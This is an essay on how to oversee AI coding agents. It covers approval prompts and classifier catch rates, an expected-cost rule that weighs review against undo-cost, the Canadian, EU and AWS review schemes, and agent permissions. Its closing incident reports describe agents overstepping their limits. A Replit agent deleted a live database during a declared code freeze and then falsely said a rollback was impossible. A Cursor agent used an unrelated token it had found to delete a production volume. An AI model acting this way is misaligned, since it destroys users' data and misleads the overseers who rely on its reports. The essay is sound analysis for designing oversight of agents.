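*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in each project determines what the command deletes, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which it will delete.

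Wu and colleagues measured how often agents caused harm on 682 coding tasks. With no approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With each of five systems that judged the text of each action, the rate was between 14.8% and 18.8%. Anthropic's auto mode had the lowest rate of the five, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so customers may see a different rate.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and shows a model what changed. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it doesn't. Only 6.7% of tasks ended in harm. In a separate test with harmful code hidden inside tools, they compared the same reviewing model with and without a report of the command's effects. The report reduced harmful outcomes from 17.6% to 7.8%, and false alarms from 61.8% to 1.0%.

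Caper can run a command before anyone approves it only because it can discard the result. It cuts off the network during the trial, since restoring the container wouldn't recall anything the command had sent. The reviewer sees the attempt to connect, but not what would have happened on the remote system. Trial runs therefore work best for changes that are already easy to undo.

People also catch more problems when they can see more context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which sounds fine, but it built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

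| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full history as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Each version had only 20 volunteers, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even the short description produced a catch rate more than three times as high as in Anthropic's experiment. The volunteers may have been more suspicious because half of their requests were bad. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to real work.

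In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people who weren't looking for danger do everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. With only a notice at the start, 8.6% spotted anything odd. Alerts that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. Participants with relevant technical expertise did no better. No participant had a specific action to approve, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the catch rates for prompts. But they suggest that an organisation can't rely on employees noticing a problem as they work.

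*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't shown what the command would do (some cases involved both). All the reports describe harm that occurred, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

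### Approval boards

Software companies have long used rarer, more formal reviews. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) drew on a survey of almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a smaller share of changes that damage a service and need repair.

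The finding about failure rates matters more here than the figure of 2.6, because boards are supposed to reduce failures. DORA sorted respondents partly by how often and how quickly they released changes, and boards make releases slower and less frequent. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes an earlier DORA finding, from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, that outside approval "had no correlation with change fail rate". Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on a separate survey, also reports no correlation between sending every change to a board and the failure rate.

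This evidence doesn't prove that boards catch nothing. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably overrepresents teams that already knew DORA's ideas. Respondents estimated their own failure rates at a single point in time. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, which could hide any benefit.

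The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked at changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board hadn't rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the regulator suggested boards might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. A board that never rejects a change may still be useful if it schedules changes so they don't conflict.

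The approval rate would also be high if most changes were sound. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. A firm that reviewed only its major changes would not have examined the changes that caused about four fifths of the incidents, although many of those incidents may have been minor.

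The FCA's findings are more favourable to formal oversight than DORA's. Firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had more successful changes, according to the website Regulation Tomorrow. This is also only a correlation, and a firm that has kept the same arrangements for years may be well run in other respects. Both findings could be right, because "governance" covers much more than a board's approval.

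DORA recommends replacing boards with review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests. That advice predates coding agents, and tests alone can miss a lot. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites 6,973 proposed changes to Django, a framework for building websites, that had all passed their tests. Stricter checks rejected 1,162 of them, or one in six. Reverted changes did not jump at the company He and colleagues studied, but this is only mildly reassuring because counting reversals misses errors that nobody has found yet.

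### Fewer prompts or better ones

People might catch more dangerous commands if they had fewer prompts to answer, since testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share as a session went on. But even early in a session, they missed about 83% of them. Unless the testers had brought the habit of clicking through from earlier work, preventing fatigue would still have left most of the dangerous commands undetected.

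*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or block all 18. Another saw only ten actions selected by a model, including all seven that went too far. The group that saw ten actions blocked 54% of those seven, while the group that saw all 18 blocked 60%.

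A third group set its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. Most of the rest got through because participants approved them when asked.

Yan found no sign that a shorter list made people more careful. But eighteen prompts in an 11-minute session may be too few to cause fatigue, so the results don't rule out a benefit from cutting hundreds of prompts to ten. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

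People approve some requests more readily than others. In Yan's group that was asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The prompts described each action in plain words, so participants could see what was at stake. Human approval can still fail for rare and serious decisions, as it did when most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

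Some engineers already focus their review on actions that are hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. It also describes a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether an action could be undone. This evidence doesn't show how many mistakes such people catch.

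The evidence favours giving people better prompts over merely giving them fewer, but fewer prompts leave more time for each one. If eight actions in 1,000 are irreversible, a person working at the speed of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would take about five minutes to review all eight with their full histories. Reviewing all 1,000 with short descriptions would take about four and a half hours and probably catch less per prompt.

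Most irreversible actions are fine, so a person who reviews only those will still approve nearly all of them and may stop reading. An organisation can check for this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did. If the furniture shop's manager approves all 20 of these imitations, her catch rate is probably below 14%, and the shop shouldn't count her approval as much of a safeguard.

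## When undo-cost should set the amount of review

A review is worth doing if the mistakes it prevents would have cost more than the review. An organisation can roughly estimate both costs before a change takes effect, and use the estimates to tell when undo-cost alone is enough to decide how much review the change should get.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a large online retailer wants its agent to merge duplicate customer records. If the agent merges records that belong to different people, staff will have to separate them by hand. To decide whether to review the merge first, the retailer needs nine estimates:

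- *p*, the chance that the change is harmful
- *h*, the harm it does each day until someone discovers it
- *d*, the detection delay in days
- *U*, the undo-cost from the moment of discovery
- *L*, the cost of living with the result instead
- *q*, the review's catch rate
- *c*, the cost of the review, including any delay
- *f*, the review's false alarm rate
- *b*, the benefit the retailer loses when the review stops a harmless change

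Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × (*hd* + min(*U*, *L*)). The formula uses the smaller of *U* and *L* because nobody would spend more on undoing a change than it costs to live with it. If the change can't be undone, *U* is infinite and the smaller term is *L*.

A review stops a share *q* of the harmful changes, so it saves that share of the expected loss. It costs *c* whatever happens. It also costs *b* whenever it stops a harmless change, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The review therefore pays when

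$$p\,q\,\bigl(hd + \min(U, L)\bigr) > c + (1-p)\,f\,b$$

This is an expected-cost calculation, not a published standard. It assumes that someone eventually discovers the harm, that the retailer then takes the cheaper option, and that stopping a harmful change adds no further cost. *h*, *U* and *L* should also include harm to customers, though a company may be tempted to leave it out.

Say the merge has a 1% chance of being harmful. A bad merge would cost $1,000 a day for two days, so *hd* is $2,000. Separating the records would cost $200,000, and leaving them merged would cost more. Assume for now that there are no false alarms. The review then saves an average of 0.01 × *q* × $202,000, or $2,020 multiplied by the catch rate.

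At 13.6%, the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the review saves about $275. At 89%, the classifier's rate on the same commands, it saves $1,798. A $500 review therefore pays only in the second case, and it needs a catch rate of about 25% to break even. (The example borrows only the catch rates. Clicking on a prompt costs far less than $500.)

The classifier stopped only 19% of harmful actions when independent researchers tested it on vague requests. At that rate the saving would be $384, and the $500 review would again cost more than it saved. To tell whether a review is worth the price, a company needs to know the catch rate as well as the undo-cost.

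False alarms can matter just as much. If the review wrongly stops 5% of harmless merges, and each of those would have been worth $5,000, the false alarms cost an average of $248 per merge. At the 13.6% catch rate, that leaves a saving of about $27 per merge before the reviewer's pay.

### When ranking by undo-cost works

The same retailer might let its agent change a checkout-page setting. An engineer could switch the setting back for $100. But if the new setting is wrong, the page will fail on some phones and the retailer will lose $50,000 of sales a day, perhaps for ten days before anyone notices. If the chance of harm is again 1%, it is worth spending about two and a half times as much on reviewing the checkout change as on reviewing the merge, although the checkout change's undo-cost is 2,000 times smaller.

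| Change | Harm before discovery | Undo-cost | Saved at a 13.6% catch rate | Saved at an 89% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging customer records | $2,000 | $200,000 | $275 | $1,798 |
| Altering the checkout page | $500,000 | $100 | $680 | $4,451 |

Ranking changes by undo-cost alone gives the right order if they are about equally likely to be harmful, reviewers are about equally good at checking them, and the reviews and their false alarms cost about the same. Harm before discovery must also be similar across changes, or small compared with the undo-cost, and undoing a change must cost less than living with the result. These conditions might roughly hold for one agent's edits to one database, if the same staff check them all and notice errors within a day.

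The conditions don't have to hold exactly, because undo-costs vary so much. If one change would cost $200,000 to undo and another $200, and neither does much harm before discovery, the expensive one should come first unless the other is over 1,000 times as likely to go wrong. If the undo-costs were $200,000 and $100,000, the order would flip if the cheaper change was more than twice as likely to go wrong. Undo-cost is therefore good for separating the top of the list from the bottom, but not for ordering changes with similar undo-costs. Sufi's disagreements with the labels in his and Waghmare's registry were also most common in the middle of the scale.

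When reviewers are short of time, the retailer should rank changes by how much money each hour of review saves. Suppose reviewing the merge takes five hours and saves $1,798, while reviewing each of several smaller changes takes one hour and saves $600. Reviewing five smaller changes would save $3,000 in the same five hours, so they should come first even though each is much easier to undo.

The rule leaves out option value. If the retailer expects to learn something useful while a change waits for review, it can count that as an extra saving.

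### Permanent trifles and reversible catastrophes

Some permanent changes hardly matter. Suppose the agent creates an account number that nobody needed, and the retailer's software never lets anyone reuse one. The only result is a gap in a list, so *L* is perhaps $5. With a 1% chance of error, a review that catches 89% of errors would save about four cents on average. It would cost 27 cents to have an employee paid $60 an hour look at the request for 16 seconds, the median time that volunteers in an earlier experiment spent on short descriptions.

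Sending every irreversible action to a person, as Waghmare and Sufi's R4 class does, would waste effort on cases like this. However, the judgment that the change is trivial has to be correct. If the agent could give a new customer an old customer's number, and this let the new customer see the old customer's orders, *L* would be much higher than $5. Judging *L* can therefore take as much care as judging *U*.

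Conversely, a change can be easy to reverse but do disastrous harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a hospital's agent might switch off the alerts that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A nurse could switch them back on in seconds, but that wouldn't help a patient who had already taken a dangerous combination.

In the hospital, the mistake is to measure only how hard the setting is to switch back and ignore its effects. Undo-cost includes any loss that remains after the switch, so a careful estimate would put this change near the top of the list. The retailer could also rank its checkout setting correctly by adding the lost sales to the undo-cost. But that requires a forecast of how long the fault will go unnoticed, which people are likely to leave out if they only ask how hard it would be to switch the setting back.

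Faster detection can be worth more than review in these cases. If an automatic alarm detected the checkout fault within an hour, the harm before discovery would fall from $500,000 to about $2,100. That saves an average of $4,979 per change, more than the review with an 89% catch rate saves, and the alarm also detects faults a reviewer would have missed. In the hospital, someone could die within an hour, so the case for checking the change before deployment is much stronger.

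### Small steps that add up

Suppose the retailer keeps 12 copies of its order history, and the agent deletes one each week to save space. Engineers can restore the history from another copy after any of the first 11 deletions, but not after the twelfth. A reviewer who compares each week with the week before sees the same routine action 12 times.

One remedy is to measure undo-cost from a fixed starting point, such as the state of the system at the last full review. The reviewer then judges how hard it would be to return to that state, which gets harder each week. A simpler remedy is to forbid the agent from deleting the last two copies.

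A series of steps can also be expensive to undo even if no single step is irreversible. Suppose an agent plans 50 edits to the retailer's product data, each of which would cost $4,000 to undo, and the plan has a 1% chance of being wrong. Reviewing one edit at an 89% catch rate saves about $36 on average, so a $500 review of each edit would cost more than it saves. One review of the whole plan would save $1,780 on average. The retailer should therefore apply its threshold for review to the whole plan. Otherwise an employee in a hurry, or an agent trying to finish its task, could avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

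Reviewing the plan works less well if the errors are independent. A reviewer who reads the plan won't find a typing error in the 37th edit. For such errors, automated checks on every edit are probably the only review worth the effort.

### When nobody knows the undo-cost

Often nobody has tried to undo a change, so its undo-cost is a guess. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that undoing a change would cost $500 and a 10% chance that it would cost $200,000, because they don't know whether the backup includes one important table. The expected cost is $20,450. If the change has a 1% chance of being harmful, but the problem would be discovered before it did any harm, a review with an 89% catch rate saves $182 on average, which doesn't justify a $500 review.

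The retailer could instead test the backup first. In the one case in ten where the table is missing, the review would save $1,780 and cost $500, for a gain of $1,280. In the other nine, the retailer would skip the review. The test is therefore worth up to $128 for this change, and the result may be useful for later ones.

Undo-cost can also be uncertain because the undo window may close before anyone notices a problem. If a change costs $200 to undo within 30 days and $40,000 to live with after that, a 10% chance of missing the window makes the average cost $4,180. That is about 21 times the $200 estimate based only on the undo command.

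If there is no time to test an unfamiliar tool, Waghmare and Sufi's default is to treat it as irreversible. This is safe for one tool, but a company with hundreds of unfamiliar tools would send nearly everything to its reviewers, who would then have little time for each request. Testing the most heavily used tools first would probably do more good than treating them all as irreversible or all as reversible.

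### Taking more risks because undo exists

People may be less careful if they believe they can undo their mistakes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives the features saved. Economists still disagree about how large that effect was, but being able to undo a decision raises the same concern.

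The rule shows how much more careless people would have to become to cancel out the benefit of a lower undo-cost. If the retailer reduces the undo-cost of the merge from $200,000 to $5,000, the loss from a harmful merge falls from $202,000 to $7,000. The chance of a harmful merge could then rise from 1% to almost 29% before the retailer would be worse off. People seem unlikely to become that careless.

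The margin is much thinner when undoing repairs only a small part of the damage. If a fault does $500,000 of harm before anyone discovers it and $100,000 of reversible harm, making the reversal free reduces the loss by only a sixth. Even with free reversal, the retailer would be worse off if the chance of harm rose from 1% to just over 1.2%.

An undo function that doesn't work is worse than none, because people take less care while the undo-cost stays the same. If the chance of a harmful merge rises to 5% and the undo function fails, the expected loss is $10,100 instead of $2,020. This is another reason to test an undo function before telling staff about it.

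Taking more risks is sometimes worthwhile. Bezos wanted Amazon's employees to experiment more with decisions they could reverse, and some of the extra experiments will produce gains that the rule leaves out.

### Paying for a way back

The retailer could spend money on making the merge easier to undo instead of on reviewing it. Suppose saving a copy of the affected records before each merge costs $300 and reduces the undo-cost to $5,000.

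| What the retailer does | Cost of the measure | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2,020 | $2,020 |
| Review with a 13.6% catch rate | $500 | $1,745 | $2,245 |
| Review with an 89% catch rate | $500 | $222 | $722 |
| Saved copy | $300 | $70 | $370 |
| Saved copy and review with an 89% catch rate | $800 | $8 | $808 |

The saved copy is the cheapest choice. Adding even the better review to it costs another $500 and saves only $62. If the retailer already has the better review, adding a saved copy costs $300 and saves only about $215. Review and reversibility are substitutes here, so a company that buys both for the same change may be paying twice for nearly the same protection.

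A saved copy helps with any bad merge, including one that looked sensible beforehand. A reviewer would have to catch over 96% of bad merges to prevent as much loss. However, if restoring the copy fails 10% of the time, the total rises to $565, and if it fails more than about 18% of the time, the better review becomes cheaper.

The number of merges also matters. The $300 might be each merge's share of a $60,000 system that the retailer uses for 200 merges. If the retailer made only 20, each one's share would be $3,000, and doing nothing would be cheaper.

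For the checkout setting, by contrast, making the undo free would save an average of only $1 per change, because nearly all the harm happens before anyone discovers the problem. A saved copy also won't help after an agent has disclosed a secret. Changes like these need more review, along with limits on what the agent can access. For most other changes inside a company's own systems, it makes sense to look for a cheap way to undo the change before asking anyone to review it.

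### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has linked reversibility to review since before AI agents were common. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements for the automated systems that federal departments use to help decide, for example, who gets a benefit or a permit. The 2023 text describes four levels of impact.

| Level | Size of impact | Typical impacts | Outside experts | Approval to operate |
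|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | "reversible and brief" | None | None |
| II | Moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" | At least one | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | Very high | "irreversible and perpetual" | At least two | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review and calls for reviewers with at least five years' relevant work experience or an equivalent mix of education and experience. For Level IV, the reviewers must produce at least two independent reports.

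In this scheme, size and permanence rise together, so it doesn't settle cases where one is high and the other is low. A small but permanent effect belongs in Level I by size and Level IV by permanence. The directive also covers how decisions affect the public, which is a separate matter from how hard the system is to remove. A department might be able to switch off its software in a minute and still be unable to help a family that lost its home after the software wrongly refused a housing benefit.

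In late 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on a draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft kept the scale from easily reversible to irreversible, but each level would also reflect the risk of the context, such as who the clients are and what technology the system uses, and the risk of the data. It would have required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II, which previously needed no approval.

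The consultation closed on 8 January 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review*, and IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* later reported that the secretariat had updated the directive. The secretariat's current guidance largely follows the draft's approach. An older version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explained that reversibility and expected duration distinguished the levels. The May 2026 version also lists context and data risk.

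The draft would also have dropped the 2023 text's requirement for recovery and continuity plans at the higher levels. This would have been a step backwards, since such plans make a failed system easier to replace. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guide to peer review still lists continuity strategies and contingency plans among the documents reviewers should get at Levels III and IV, so departments apparently still need to prepare them.

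### One question among 65

A department finds a system's level by filling in a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation. A system that scores up to 25% of the risk points is Level I, and each further 25 percentage points or so raises it by a level.

The revised questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has one question on whether the impacts are reversible, with four answers from "reversible" to "irreversible", and another on how long they could last. The average risk question is worth 2.6 points. If the reversibility question were worth four, changing the answer from one extreme to the other could move the total by at most 2.4 percentage points, which would rarely change a system's level.

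Even together, the questions about impact are worth only 52 points, or 31% of the total. If a system had the worst possible answer to every one of them, with irreversible, perpetual and very serious effects on people's rights and health, but scored nothing elsewhere, it would be in Level II, which needs only one expert. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, because the questionnaire also covers matters like the type of decision and the data, but this one would need about 35 more to reach Level III. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than those about impact.

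A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points then gets 15% off its risk score. A system with 130 risk points, just inside Level IV, would drop to about 110, which is in Level III, where it needs one expert instead of two. Some mitigation points are for giving people a way to challenge decisions, which makes errors easier to correct, but others are for consulting colleagues or documenting data quality, which doesn't make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

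The treatment of missing answers is harder to defend. The secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer, so a department that doesn't know whether its decisions are reversible would presumably answer "reversible". This is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's default, and it rewards a department for not finding out.

There are two safeguards. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes live, when they should know more, and outside experts must check the answers. But Level I systems don't get an outside expert, so if enough unknown answers keep a system in Level I, nobody outside the department has to check whether it belongs there.

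In an assessment published by the Government of Canada, a low-scoring employment insurance model has "None" entered for required training, continuity planning and approval. That may well be right for this model, but it shows how much depends on the score.

This doesn't make the questionnaire a bad measure of overall risk. Likelihood, scale and the people affected all matter, and a score based on reversibility alone would get many cases wrong. But adding up points lets a low score on one question offset a high score on another, whereas the rule for when review is worthwhile multiplies likelihood by loss. When the loss is enormous and permanent, a reassuring answer about who collected the data should do little to offset it. Setting a minimum level for serious, irreversible impacts, whatever the total score, would fix this without removing any questions.

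### Harms the EU won't call reversible

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those on a list of uses in its Annex III. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to that list and sets out 11 criteria for judging whether a use is risky enough. One criterion, in paragraph 2(i), is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission must take the available technical solutions into account, but it may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

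Because of this exclusion, the criterion can hardly help the Commission distinguish one candidate from another. The Commission can only add uses that risk harming health, safety or fundamental rights, so the outcomes it is most worried about will always count as hard to reverse.

The exclusion does make it harder to treat compensation as if it undid the harm. Suppose an automated system wrongly rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, and the employer offers her an interview a month later. The employer might consider the mistake easily fixed. Under the Act, the Commission can't call the outcome easily reversible, even if the employer has an excellent appeals process. The Commission must also disregard claims for damages when it applies another criterion, whether existing law gives people effective redress.

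The drawback is that small and large harms are treated alike. If the employer corrected the rejection after five minutes, before the applicant had seen it, little would be left to undo. Separating small harms from large ones requires other criteria, such as the intensity of the harm and the number of people it could affect.

Article 7 guides the Commission's choice of rules and doesn't cover which of its own changes a company should review. It applies from December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed Article 6 but not the criteria in Article 7.

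### Approval tiers for agents

Canada's directive and the EU's list deal with whole systems or uses, while guidance for agents comes closer to ranking individual actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations assess an agent's risk by considering whether its actions can be reversed, along with other factors such as its access to sensitive data and its degree of autonomy. The framework also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.

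Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, offers more detailed instructions in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. It sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent goes ahead |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent goes ahead and an operator knows about it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person's explicit approval |

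The "or" in the last row means that the checkout setting would need approval because it is high-risk, even though its undo-cost is low. This is the right result, which a ranking by undo-cost alone would miss. But the retailer's wasted account number would also need approval, because it is irreversible. Adding a minimum loss to the last tier would keep such trivial cases from reaching reviewers.

The middle tier is notification. Unlike review, telling an operator about an action doesn't stop it, so the catch rate is zero, but it can shorten the detection delay. Notification is therefore most useful for actions that do harm gradually and that the operator can still undo. It comes too late to help when an action does all its damage at once.

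AWS also recommends an automated check before any request reaches a person, so that people see mainly the ambiguous cases. If nobody answers in time, the system should pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default. This limits the delay, which can be a large part of *c* when an agent stops work until someone responds.

Each request should describe the action, assess its impact, and include a history of what the agent has done and the agent's reasoning. More history seemed to help volunteers judge requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Including the agent's reasoning is more questionable. Anthropic withholds that reasoning from its classifier because the classifier could be persuaded by it, and people may be just as easy to persuade.

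AWS gives no figures for how many harmful actions its tiers stop, and no thresholds for "high-risk" or "medium-risk". A company that adopts the tiers still has to estimate its own losses and catch rates. The decision logs that AWS recommends, which record each reviewer's name and reasons, would help the company estimate losses if staff later added the loss from each mistake. To estimate catch rates, the company would have to plant test requests, as Anthropic's vendor did.

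## Tool permissions and the actions taken under them

The furniture shop's manager can withdraw her agent's permissions in a second, but doing so won't recall emails it has sent or restore database rows it has deleted. Granting a permission is therefore as hard to undo as whatever the agent does with it before someone withdraws it.

Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop the harm. An account the agent created may still work, and a job it scheduled may keep running. Many permissions take the form of a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone with a copy can use it until someone cancels the token itself.

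### Ranking a permission by its worst use

When the manager grants a permission, she doesn't know which actions the agent will take under it. She can still rank the permission by the mistake that would be hardest to undo. She has to consider the agent's other permissions too, because the agent can combine them.

Suppose the agent already has permission to read the customer list, which changes nothing by itself. Permission to send emails, on its own, might lead to a rude message that costs £500 to put right. But an agent with both permissions could email the whole list to a stranger, which would cost £50,000. If *G* is the set of permissions the agent already has and *g* is the new one, the permission's rank is

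$$\max_{s \,\in\, S(G \cup \{g\})} U(s)$$

Here *S* is the set of all sequences of actions that the permissions allow together, and *U(s)* is the undo-cost of a sequence. Nobody can list every sequence, so in practice the manager could look at everything the agent can read, everywhere it can send things, and everything it can delete. If she considers each permission separately, she will miss the £50,000 risk.

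Reviewing permissions is a good use of limited review time, because one decision covers many actions. Suppose an agent will use a permission 10,000 times, and each use has a one in a million chance of causing a £50,000 loss. Checking a single use is worth at most 5p, which is less than the reviewer's time costs. Removing the dangerous part of the permission beforehand is worth up to £500.

Ranking by the worst use puts every agent that can run shell commands, including most coding agents, at the top. To tell these agents apart, an organisation also has to look at what the shell can reach, including any passwords and tokens stored on the same machine.

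### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's February 2026 count of irreversible actions covered a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, from the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Roughly 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

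For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the calls Claude classified. They checked its judgement against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73%.

Judging tool calls one at a time also makes the 0.8% figure hard to interpret, because a call that deletes something may not show whether copies exist. Claude could not tell real actions from tests, so some of the 8,000 emails, trades and deletions may have been tests.

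The rate of irreversible calls would probably be higher for many businesses, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually reverse an edit. If every irreversible call had come from the other half, the rate there would be about 1.6%. Even a low rate per call can affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls per task would do something irreversible in 55% of its tasks. The real share is likely lower, because these calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

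Anthropic advises against rules that require people to approve every action, arguing that it is enough for them to be in a position to intervene. Its data suggest that users of Claude Code already work this way. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches in which it works on its own), compared with 5% for new users.

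Intervening later is reasonable for changes that people can reverse, but it doesn't help much when a deletion takes only seconds, as in two of the following incidents.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit offers an agent that writes software from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, the agent could write to the app's live database because Replit used the same database for testing and for real data. Lemkin hadn't realised this.

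Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. When some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Neither SaaStr nor Fortune (2025) reports how long Lemkin took to notice.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He believed this, but it was false, and he later recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that backups allowed a one-click restore. Even so, Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* repeated the claim that there had been no rollback.

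Replit rolls a project back to a checkpoint, which its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes as a snapshot of the project's files, its connected databases and the conversation with the agent. Neon explains that Replit can open a separate branch of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, so the user can preview the old version without touching the live data. A full rollback discards everything that happened after the checkpoint, including changes the user wanted to keep.

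SaaStr calls the agent's false statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance is enough to explain the statement. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. The Stack doubted that an app built so quickly deserved to be called "production". Lemkin didn't publish all his prompts, so outsiders can't check exactly what he asked for.

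Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and giving the agent access to its documentation. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how he lost the company's database on Friday 24 April. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. By his account, it happened as follows:

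1. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.
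4. The backups that Crane knew about were stored in the same volume and disappeared with it.

The agent had permission to read files and run commands, but nobody had given it permission to delete live data. One of the files it could read contained a token that could be used to delete almost anything in the account.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. After more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

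Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, and that both sides said the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. Finding out that the data was recoverable had taken far longer than recovering it. The rental firms' disrupted weekend was part of what no backup could undo.

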